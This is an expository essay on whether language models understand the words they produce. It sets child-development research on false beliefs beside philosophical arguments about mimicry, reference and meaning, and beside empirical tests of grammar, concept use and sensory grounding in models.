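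In 1989, Chris Moore and colleagues tested whether children understand the difference between "think" and "know". They hid an object and gave children conflicting clues, such as one speaker saying "I think it's in the red box" and another saying "I know it's in the blue box". Four-year-olds tended to trust the speaker who said "know", but three-year-olds showed no preference.

In *With Language in Mind*, de Villiers (2021) argues that the grammar of "think that" sentences helps children reason about false beliefs. If Lizzie spreads hand cream on her toast by mistake, "She thought it was the butter" is true, although it contains the false claim "it was the butter". A child who has mastered such sentences can represent what Lizzie believes without believing it herself. When de Villiers and Peter de Villiers showed children silent films of mistakes like this, three-year-olds laughed but gave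 explanations such as "She likes that". Four- and five-year-olds often explained what the person had thought.

To test mastery of the grammar, de Villiers and Jennie Pyers used short stories in which, for example, a woman said that a girl had a bug in her hair, but it was only a leaf. They asked children what the woman had said was in the girl's hair. The answer is "a bug", and children who say "a leaf" have replaced the woman's claim with the truth. Children don't have to guess what anyone is thinking, since they have just heard what the woman said. The researchers tested children three times during a preschool year and found that they passed these questions before they passed false-belief tasks.

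Training experiments partly support de Villiers. Children learning English, German, French or Mandarin got better at false-belief tasks after practising sentences about what people said. French autistic children who practised these sentences improved more than a group that practised vocabulary. But some children improved after false-belief training that didn't use such sentences, and in the Mandarin experiment some came to understand false beliefs without getting better at the sentences. Learning the grammar of these sentences may help, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

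Comparisons between children also give conflicting results. Westra cites a 2007 meta-analysis that found no special role for any one aspect of language. After allowing for age, language as a whole accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well children understood minds. De Villiers cites a 2017 meta-analysis, which suggests that "think that" sentences matter a good deal for children whose language is delayed. Those children may rely on grammar more than others do, or the wider spread in their abilities may just make the connection easier to detect.

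After a school in Managua, Nicaragua, expanded in 1977, deaf pupils there began to create their own sign language, which at first had no words for mental states. Pyers and Ann Senghas found that adults who had learnt this early version failed a false-belief task that required no language, while younger signers, who had learnt a richer version, usually passed. Several years later, the older signers did much better. By then they had probably learnt to talk about mental states from younger signers, but they would also have had more conversations about what people think, so it is hard to tell which made the difference. Even when these adults failed the task, they clearly had beliefs about where they lived and what they had eaten for breakfast.

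Westra thinks that young children often fail because they misunderstand the question. If someone asks why Sally opened the cookie jar, people say that she wanted a cookie, without adding that she believed there were some inside. Children therefore don't expect a question to be about beliefs. When an experimenter asks where Sally will look for her marble, a child may think this means where she has to look to find it. Siegal, who later criticised the Earth interviews, and Karen Beattie found in 1991 that three-year-olds tended to pass if asked where Sally would look first. The word "first" suggests that she may have to look again. So a child who gives a wrong answer about Sally, like one who draws a flat Earth, may be sincerely answering a different question.

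### Evidence beyond the words

Suppose a girl runs downstairs and says, "There's a spider in the bath." If she believes it, she is being sincere, and her claim should be reasonably stable, so that she tells her mother the same thing she told her father. She should be able to draw some inferences from it, for example that somebody has to remove the spider before her bath. Her actions should also fit the belief, so if she dislikes spiders, she won't climb in.

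A believer doesn't have to do all of this. The paralysed Frenchwoman who bent her forearm to pick out the year Paris was liberated could hardly act on her belief in any other way, but her answers were good evidence that she held it. People also change their minds for good reasons. If the girl says ten minutes later that there is no spider, she may have looked again.

Pretence is harder to rule out, because it can involve inference and action too. A boy who announces that the carpet is a lake may keep this up all afternoon, tell his sister that her feet are wet and climb along the sofa to reach the door. But his conclusions and actions usually stay within the game, and he runs straight across the carpet when his father calls him for ice cream.

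## Arguments on whether the inference holds for language models

If someone tells a chatbot that she has lost a ball, it may reply, "Have you looked under the sofa? Balls often roll there." If a three-year-old said this, her parents would be right to conclude that she understood the words, because children who don't understand rarely say such things at the right moment. The chatbot's reply isn't automatically such strong evidence of understanding, because engineers trained the language model behind it to continue text as people would. If that training succeeded, the model would be fluent whether or not it understood anything, unless this kind of fluency requires understanding.

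At least four explanations fit the reply. The model may be repeating a passage it has memorised, or blending many similar passages, since stories about lost balls are common. It may have learnt how the words "ball", "roll" and "sofa" relate to one another without connecting them with balls and sofas. Or it may understand the words. Memorisation is the easiest to rule out as a general explanation. Millière and Buckner report that language models store some of their training text word for word, but can store only a limited amount and also write text that appears nowhere in it. They are therefore not the look-up machine Block imagined. Blending is harder to rule out. Sceptics think models do well on tasks that resemble their training examples and fail on less familiar ones, and superficial changes to a task do sometimes make a model fail.

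### The mimicry argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, develop this suspicion into an argument about consciousness that applies equally to understanding. They begin with the gopher snake, which shakes its tail in dry brush and so looks and sounds like a rattlesnake. A rattlesnake's rattle indicates venom, but the gopher snake has none. It shakes its tail because other animals react to the resemblance.

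Mimicry in this sense involves an original, a mimic and a receiver. The mimic has a noticeable feature because it resembles a feature of the original that the receiver treats as a sign of something else, such as venom. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is a simple case. Its designers chose the sound because English speakers use it to greet people, but the toy does not intend to greet anyone.

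Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models have the same structure. A person who writes that the capital of California is Sacramento normally knows that it is. A model writes the same sentence because its training made its output resemble human text, for readers who will take it as an answer. The first stage rewards only this resemblance, so the model's output depends on what people have written about California, and a different capital would change it only if the texts changed too.

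The argument's first premise is that when one thing mimics another, the shared feature is not normally enough to show that the mimic has what the feature indicates in the original. The second is that many AI systems, including today's language models, are mimics. The argument concludes that we can't infer from their fluent text what we would infer from a person's. This doesn't rule out understanding or belief, because a mimic may happen to have what the feature indicates. Viceroy butterflies, which resemble toxic monarchs, might be toxic to some predators too.

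Children also copy what they hear, but Schwitzgebel and Pober think most of this copying is not mimicry. If an adult says "blicket" while holding up a blicket and a child repeats it, the child says the word because she has taken it to name the object. A child who grabs a pretend briefcase and announces that she is late for work is mimicking, so her words are not evidence that she has a job. The borrowed phrases of some children with hydrocephalus may be closer to mimicry than to ordinary speech, which would help explain why these phrases are poor evidence of understanding.

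Two qualifications allow for the possibility that some models understand. First, developers can reward a model in later training for correct answers or successful actions, which makes it less of a pure mimic, although Schwitzgebel and Pober think its fluency still comes mainly from the first stage of training. Second, some abilities are so hard to imitate that the only practical way to do it is to acquire them. Schwitzgebel and Pober give the example of long-term memory, since the obvious way to act reliably as if one had it is to have it. A toy can say "hello" without understanding anything, but it is much less clear that a system could answer unexpected questions for hours without understanding any of them.

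### Whether training explains understanding away

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply to arguments of this type, which use a model's origins to undermine claims about its mind. They distinguish arguments that we don't need to attribute understanding to the model, because its training already explains the text, from arguments that a model with the wrong kind of history can't understand.

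To show that understanding is unnecessary to explain a model's fluent speech, a critic needs a better competing explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that "it predicts the next word" competes with understanding. Correctly continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a task in both logic and prediction, so a model might learn to reason because reasoning helps it predict. Similarly, explaining people's speech by their neurons doesn't rule out that they understand what they say.

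They also doubt that the critic's explanation is better. Next-word prediction would explain any text a model produced, sensible or not, so we can't use it to predict which questions the model will get right. If a model understands "under", we should expect it to answer correctly about shoes and chairs as well as balls and sofas. The explanation that mentions understanding is therefore easier to prove wrong, and more informative if its predictions hold.

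Other critics point to how models are trained. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a model's text can't be based on any representation of the reader's mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent people's intentions because this helps it to predict what they write, or to produce replies that people rank highly. They add that it is hard to prove that a model hasn't learnt to do this.

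These replies work against the claim that training rules out understanding. Schwitzgebel and Pober make a weaker claim, that fluency is no longer enough to establish it. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that a model's training on human descriptions of experience is plausibly a complete explanation of its reports of experience, and one that competes with the idea that the model is conscious. The two sides still disagree about where to start. Grzankowski and colleagues would attribute at least simple mental states to a system that seems to have them, unless given a good reason not to. Schwitzgebel and Pober think a history of mimicry is such a reason.

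Schwitzgebel and Pober have the stronger case about fluency alone. Developers select models for sounding right, so we can learn little from a model's fluency about how it produces it. In the likelihood ratio, the probability of fluent text given no understanding is much higher for a model than for a child. But nobody knows how high that probability is for long conversations on unfamiliar subjects, and we can't work it out from a description of the training.

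A model's wrong answers also need careful interpretation. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says, "That boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this apparent recitation with a well-known human mistake. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. This mistake shows that they answered too quickly from a familiar pattern, not that they can't understand the question.

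### What Turing tests measure

Descartes thought that no machine could reply aptly to whatever people said to it. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested recent systems with a version of Turing's game. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then judged which was the person. If participants couldn't tell the difference, they would mistake the machine for the person about half the time.

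When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants took it for the person 73% of the time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives 56% for Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. According to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, these rates fell to 36% and 38%, respectively, without the persona instructions. Participants took GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, for the person only 21% of the time, and ELIZA, the keyword program from 1966, 23% of the time.

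These results make Descartes's premise hard to defend, at least for short conversations, but they are a poor measure of understanding. If the percentages measured understanding, the people whom GPT-4.5 beat would have understood less than it did, and ELIZA would have understood about as much as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's percentage about doubled after it was given advice about its persona, which probably changed its tone and could not plausibly have doubled its understanding. Jones attributed the models' success to humanlike tone, directness, humour and fallibility, which a participant looking for a person will notice more than a correct answer.

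*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes the related criticism that a machine can pass because developers have optimised it for a very simple version of the test, which people themselves do badly at. Turing's examiner, by contrast, already knew that the poet was human and was testing only understanding. A questioner who knows she is talking to a machine can also concentrate on understanding.

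### The octopus and text without the world

In 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, however well it converses. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

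The prediction in this story has aged badly as a guide to language models. A current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears, partly because it has read far more about them than two islanders would ever write. Bender and Koller's principle is harder to dismiss. They take meaning to connect words with what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. A system that has only ever received words would lack that connection even if its advice were excellent. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had raised a similar problem in 1990 by pointing out that nobody could learn a first language from a dictionary, since each definition leads only to more words. (Developers now train many models on images as well, and the octopus story doesn't cover those.)

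The story combines three separate questions: whether the octopus's messages have meaning, whether the octopus refers to anything, and whether it understands. The answers can differ even for people. If a singer who has learned only how to pronounce German reads a German newspaper aloud, the sentences have their usual meaning, but she doesn't understand them. Recanati's patient refers to arthritis when she tells her husband she has it, but she hardly understands the word. The first inference is about understanding, so showing that a model's words have meaning or that the model refers to things would not be enough to support it.

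### Reference inherited from other speakers

People can talk about things they have never encountered and are wrong about. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use this to answer the octopus argument. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) adapts an example from them in which Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she tells her teacher this, what she says is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. She refers to him through a chain of speakers that leads back to the people who named him.

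Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text a model learns from comes from the same chains of use that connect speakers' words to what they refer to. The octopus argument leaves out this history and treats the text as mere shapes. If a model can count as part of the community that uses "Peano" to refer to Peano, it can refer to him too, even if it has no way of recognising a mathematician.

Kripke, whose account of names they draw on, also required that someone who learns a name intend to use it for the same person as the speaker who passed it on. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, assumes that models have no intentions but argues that their design keeps the reference constant without them. People's intentions matter because people are free to give an old name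 a new use, whereas engineers build models to continue using names as the training text does.

According to Millière and Buckner, Jessica Pepp drops the requirement altogether. She cites people who refer to things involuntarily and children who use names competently, and argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a reference. The comparison with children is persuasive. A toddler who has heard her parents talk about an uncle called Joe may be talking about him when she says "Joe", though she has probably not formed any intention about how to use names.

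Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think that a model's words inherit their meaning from human text, somewhat as a photocopy derives its meaning from the original page. But they point out that models can also introduce new names, which this inheritance can't explain. For example, a model may draw a picture out of typed characters and name a part that nobody has named before, so there is no reference to inherit. They suggest that the model may then have an intention to refer, in the interpretationist sense that attributing this intention to the model best explains what it does. Pepp suggests a more basic ability to have an object in mind.

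If Koch or Pepp is right, models can refer to many things. But the less reference requires, the weaker it is as evidence of understanding. Lucy, for example, can talk about Peano while knowing nothing true about him except, perhaps, that people call him Peano.

### Conceptual roles and functions

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answer the octopus argument without relying on reference. They hold that a word's meaning comes from its conceptual role, its place among the other concepts a speaker reasons with. Millière and Buckner cite two of Piantadosi and Hill's examples, "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful although neither refers to a clear object in the world. People write a lot about how concepts are related, so a model could learn these roles from text.

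On this reply, a model that reliably draws the right conclusions from words understands a good part of their inferential meaning, like a child who knows only that an hour is longer than a minute. It is unclear whether a model has learnt inferences or only associations. "Doctor" and "nurse" often occur together, for example, but nobody can infer that someone is a nurse because he is a doctor. Millière and Buckner also note that Block's own version of the theory included connections with perception and action, which a text-only model lacks.

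Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the same pattern can have many interpretations. On a conceptual-role account, someone means "and" if she is disposed to infer "A and B" from A and B, and to infer each part from the whole. A circuit that lights a lamp only when two switches are on has a matching structure, but it doesn't mean "and". They conclude that the pattern gives "and" its meaning only if A and B already stand for claims that can be true or false. The objection is strong for a single word, but it is harder to imagine a circuit that matches the relations among "sofa", "under", "ball" and thousands of other words, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye think some alternative interpretation would always exist.

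Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière try to connect a model's internal states to the world through the functions of those states. Millière and Buckner explain the idea with a frog whose brain enters a certain state when it sees a fly, and occasionally when it sees a bee. The response to a bee counts as an error only if the state's function is to detect flies, and evolution can give it that function. Training selects a model's internal states much as evolution selects the frog's. Training to predict the next word seems to give those states only the function of tracking text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human preferences can select states for tracking the world.

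Schwitzgebel and Pober's qualification about later training supports the same conclusion, since they think that rewarding correct answers makes a model less of a mimic. Much depends on whether the people who rank a model's answers check the facts. If they do, its internal states may come to have the function of getting facts right, but if they choose whatever sounds right, the training selects for more mimicry.

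### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that all these replies fail because a model's outputs have no literal meaning. They argue that words have literal meaning on a given occasion only if someone produces them with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions.

For the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say her statement is false, even though her listeners naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat. Her intention therefore helps determine what "bat" means. What "tall" means also depends on what the speaker has in mind, since a boy of 130 centimetres is tall for a five-year-old but short for a person.

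They then extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. Any string of sounds could have meant something else if people had adopted different conventions, so something must tie a speaker's words to one set of conventions. They think the tie is made by her beliefs about what the words mean and her intention to communicate. They anticipate the objection that young children use words well without having any concept of a convention, and reply that these attitudes can be implicit. If a girl's thought about the animal explains why she says "bat", she has the required intention, even if she couldn't describe it.

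Pepp's comparison makes this answer harder to defend. A toddler who repeats "Joe" may have little in mind beyond a readiness to use the name as her parents do. If that counts as an implicit intention, the requirement is weak, and Koch could reply that a model's design meets it or replaces it. If it doesn't count, the toddler's word has no meaning either, which is hard to believe. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that Sita can report someone else's remark about a bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and that her report then takes its meaning from the speaker. They would reply that she still defers to the speaker and that a model can't defer.

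In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green rejects the first premise by distinguishing linguistic meaning, which is what words conventionally mean in a community, from speaker meaning, which is what someone is trying to get across. He uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green could perform one by saying "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it is Swahili for "The dog barks", as long as he treated the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. The words would still mean that the dog barks. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would not form words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings, whether or not they understand them.

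Koch agrees that models can produce meaningful names but objects that a phatic act requires an intention to speak a particular language. In one of his examples, someone coughs and happens to make a noise just like "go". In another, from Searle, an American soldier captured by Italians recites a line of German poetry he doesn't understand so that they will take him for a German. The cough isn't a word, but it lacks sensitivity to grammar as well as intention. The soldier's line is German, and he does intend to speak German. Neither example therefore shows that intention is needed in addition to grammatical sensitivity. A language model may be the first familiar case of grammatical sensitivity without that intention.

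Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reaches a conclusion close to Green's. He argues that the meaning of words depends on an existing language, so a model's outputs can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states with content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare such outputs to a trail in the sand that an ant accidentally makes in the shape of a sentence. Readers give the trail a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and can even learn something true by doing so. But the trail resembles English by coincidence, whereas a model writes English because English speakers wrote its training text. The first premise is plausible when applied to what Sita meant by "bat", but much less plausible when applied to the claim that a model's "bat" isn't an English word.

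Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models work. A model's tokens often don't match meaningful units, and software turns each one into a list of numbers called a vector. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the sports equipment, so nothing inside the model could settle which one it means. But the vector is the same only at the start. As Millière and Buckner explain, each layer of the network adjusts a token's vector according to the tokens around it. By the later layers, "bat" in a sentence about caves can have a very different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket.

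Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that, since models learn only to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs they have must be about tokens. Millière and Buckner warn against exactly this step, which they call the redescription fallacy. In another argument, Hattiangadi and Schoubye suppose that English speakers gave their words wildly different meanings but all the statistics of their text stayed the same. The model would turn out the same, so it seems insensitive to meaning. But Burge's patient would also be the same inside if his community used "arthritis" differently, and Burge concluded that his beliefs would be different, not that he had none. At most, the argument shows that the model's internal workings alone don't fix the meanings of its words.

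Tiehen defends a narrower version of the second premise in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*. He leaves open whether models have intentions, but denies that they can have intentions about other people's minds, which he thinks speakers need to assert anything. He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that nobody can learn causes from statistics alone. For example, in Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836, the probability of rain was 71% higher on days within a month of church prayers for rain than on other days. The prayers probably didn't bring the rain. Droughts made people pray, and droughts there tended to end in rain, but the correlation alone doesn't show this.

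Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim about models is controversial. Text also differs from weather records because it contains people's explanations of what causes what, and a model might learn from these. Children pose another difficulty, because three-year-olds often fail false-belief tasks yet tell their parents where the ball is and mean it. Many of them couldn't do this if assertion required a full theory of how other minds work. Even if Tiehen is right, he has shown only that models lack speaker meaning, and their words could still have linguistic meaning, as Green holds.

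The second premise also matters more to the first inference than the first premise does. If the first is false, a model's sentences may be meaningful even though it understands nothing, like those in the newspaper that the singer reads aloud. If the second is true because models have no implicit grasp of what words mean, they don't understand the words, even if their sentences are meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit belief about meaning as a set of internal states that correspond systematically to what the words are about. Researchers can test and examine a trained model to investigate whether it has such states and uses them when it replies.

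## Tests of grammar and word understanding in language models

A model's fluency reveals little about how it produces its text, so researchers test language models in some of the ways psychologists test children. They have a model choose between two words, train it on sentences that fit more than one rule, or ask it to apply a word it has just defined. Unlike psychologists studying children, they can also find a piece of information inside the system, delete it and see what goes wrong.

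### Choosing between "is" and "are"

After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are", because the keys are the subject. A speaker who matched the verb to the nearest noun would say "is". The two continuations form a minimal pair, which is a pair of sentences that differ only in one feature that makes one of them ungrammatical. Researchers don't have to ask the model which is correct. They look up the probability it gives each word, and it passes if

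P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet)

According to Millière and Buckner, many experiments of this kind, covering a wide range of grammar, have found that modern models' predictions depend on sentence structure and not only on which words are close together.

A model that always gave "are" the higher probability would also pass this test. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) therefore gives credit only if a model gets two versions right. The model has to give "knows" a higher probability than "know" after "The farmer near the clerks", and the reverse after "The farmers near the clerk". A model that always favors one form fails, and so does one that matches the verb to the nearest noun.

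The two sentences in a minimal pair express nearly the same message, so a difference in their probabilities mostly reflects grammar. Comparing unrelated sentences is much less informative. A model may assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The keys is on the table" than to "The keys to the volcano are purple", because people mention keys on tables more often. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning on 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. Within pairs, the differences between models' probabilities correlated with the differences that people perceived. Without the pairing, probability was poor at separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

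### Learning a rule from ambiguous sentences

A recent model may be reciting the answer from its training data, because "The keys to the cabinet" has appeared in many papers about language models. Researchers can rule this out by training a small model themselves and controlling all of its training data.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small models from scratch on artificial English sentences. In one task, the models had to turn statements into questions, such as "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get this answer by moving the first helping verb to the front, or by moving the helping verb that belongs to the main verb. The second rule requires some grasp of how the words are grouped. Every question in the training data fitted both rules.

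The researchers then used statements for which the two rules produce different questions, such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." Moving the first helping verb gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", while the structural rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" During training, the models had copied statements like this one but had never seen one turned into a question, so they couldn't have memorised the answer. Models that learnt by predicting every next word in the training text consistently followed the structural rule in this task and others, including verb agreement. Models that learnt in other ways, for instance by predicting only the question, often didn't follow it.

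Ahuja and colleagues suggest that these models learn the structural rule when it belongs to the simplest grammar that fits their training text. In one case where a grammar based on word order was simpler, the models did not generalise by structure. Inside a model that followed the structural rule, the researchers also found a part of the network that followed the word-order rule.

The order of a model's training data may also matter. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) describes an experiment by Mueller and Linzen in which models learnt structural rules more readily if their training began with the simpler language adults use with children.

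### Finding and deleting grammatical number

If a model picks "are" because "keys" is plural, it should have a record somewhere that "keys" is plural. Researchers look for such records with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022), the model was BERT, an older system that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. At each of its 12 layers, BERT represents a word as a list of 768 numbers, **r**. The probe has 768 weights of its own, **θ**, and computes

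P(singular) = σ(**θ** · **r** + *b*)

The dot means that the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The constant *b* is added to that sum, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers adjusted the weights until the probe was as accurate as possible on words whose grammatical number they knew. The probe could then identify nouns as singular or plural almost perfectly at every layer.

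A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. A doctor can estimate a girl's age from an X-ray of her wrist, but she doesn't consult her wrist bones when someone asks how old she is. To find out whether BERT used the information, Lasri and colleagues removed it by replacing **r** with

**r**′ = **r** − [(**θ** · **r**) / (**θ** · **θ**)] **θ**

This subtracts the part of **r** that the probe was reading. For example, if **r** had two numbers instead of 768, with **r** = (3, 5) and **θ** = (1, 0), the result would be (0, 5). The researchers then trained a new probe on what was left, subtracted again, and continued until no probe of this kind could find the information. BERT became worse at choosing the right verb when it processed sentences with the altered numbers, so it had been using the information that the probes found.

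The same method showed that BERT encoded grammatical number differently for nouns and verbs. The model passed this information from the subject to its verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words in the sentence. A system that had only stored whole sentences would not need to encode number or pass it between words.

### Grammar without word meaning

These experiments are good evidence that models do more than recite grammatical sentences, but they provide little evidence about whether models know what words mean. The small models that Ahuja and colleagues trained were given only artificial sentences about walruses, zebras, yaks and other animals. They could not have learned from these that a walrus lives in the sea, or even that it is an animal, yet they could turn a new statement about a walrus into a correct question. Abe was in a similar position when he said "A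 wick is a candle", although he did know what a candle was.

Mahowald and colleagues separate formal competence, which is getting the form of a language right, from functional competence, which is using it to do things in the world. In 2024 they judged that models were close to people in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence. Functional competence has improved a great deal since then, but the distinction is still useful because testing how well a model handles agreement doesn't show whether it can apply the words.

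### Defining a word and misapplying it

GPT-4o once clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in this scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They named the phenomenon after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

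In the theory of Mancoridis and colleagues, short tests work for people because people misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. A good definition therefore normally shows that a person can also apply the word. The theory represents an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each possible definition or example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions is a keystone if every human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on the keystone but not everywhere.

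The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as "slant rhyme", "Pareto optimality" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, the models then had to judge whether something was an example, produce an example on request, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They got about 28% of the judgements wrong, compared with 50% for guessing, and failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The researchers reported the error rate for judgements as 55% because they doubled it so that guessing would score 100%.

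In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it without being told where it came from. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, did so in less than 2%. But such models weren't always better at applying concepts. DeepSeek-R1, which also works this way, was slightly better than DeepSeek's ordinary model at judging examples but clearly worse at editing them.

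Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks as the models. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to use them. The researchers do give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, which is reasonable, but a few examples can't show how often people would fail. Some of the models' mistakes may also have been disagreements about difficult cases. For the psychological concepts, the models classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts decided the right answers.

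People can also have the opposite problem, applying a concept they can't explain. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives the example of a child who reliably sorts unfamiliar pets into cats and dogs but can't explain the difference. She plausibly understands something about cats and dogs. The models seem to have had more trouble applying concepts than defining them. Their definitions were nearly always correct, so a correct definition did little to show which concepts they could apply.

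Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on 2026 models. The seven models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors are much more capable. The published rates are therefore probably too high for current systems, by an unknown amount. This problem is common enough that *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits academic papers for it, comparing the models researchers tested with the strongest ones available at the time.

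### Writing better than reading

Infants understand many more words than they can say. In 2023 some models seemed to show the opposite pattern. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) compared how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced good answers with how well they recognised them. For example, a model had to continue a conversation and then pick the best continuation from a list. Human judges rated the written answers, and people also did the recognition tasks.

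On 10 of the 13 sets of tasks, at least one of the two models wrote better answers than people did but was worse at picking the right answer from a list. Both models showed this pattern on seven of the sets. The gap grew when the wrong options were more tempting. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the other summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors, while people's accuracy stayed high. GPT-4 also wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design.

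West and colleagues explain this by how the models learn. Developers train a model directly to produce text like that of experts, so it may learn to do so without the understanding that an expert needed first. A child has to understand some of what she hears before she can say much of her own. This contrast is slightly overstated, because a model also has to process what it has read in order to continue it. The two tasks also differ in strictness, since a human judge may accept many continuations of a conversation, but only one option on the list counts as correct. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because people did both kinds of task. However, the human "written answers" came from existing data sets and may not have been people's best efforts. For the questions about a model's own stories, West and colleagues assumed without testing that people would answer almost perfectly about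 stories they had written.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but they did establish that a model's writing can be a poor guide to how well it reads. Finding out whether current models still have such a gap would require running the same tasks on them. In a 2026 experiment with abstract words, the pattern was nearly the opposite, and models came closer to people when answering direct questions than when writing freely.

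### What flowers smell like

Both of these results concern skills that a model could in principle learn from text. But people learn part of what "flower" means by seeing, smelling and picking flowers. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how much of this knowledge models can get without such experience. They had four models rate about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated. Some ratings covered general features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others covered how much people experience a thing through each of six senses, including smell, or through movements of five parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

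The researchers compared each model's ratings with those of individual people, and individual people's ratings with one another. For each model, the table gives the number of features on which its ratings were not detectably less similar to a person's ratings than another person's were.

| Type of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7 features) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
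| Senses (6 features) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5 features) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learnt from text alone, and neither matched people on any of the senses or movements. GPT-4 had also learnt from images, which seems to have helped. Its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest for features closely connected with sight, and the closeness of that connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in its improvement. But GPT-4 was also a stronger model in other ways, and Google's Gemini, which had learnt from images too, still didn't match people on any of the senses. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, add that language is hard to separate from the senses because people put so much of what they see and feel into words. Blind adults' knowledge of "sparkle" and "peek" supports this.

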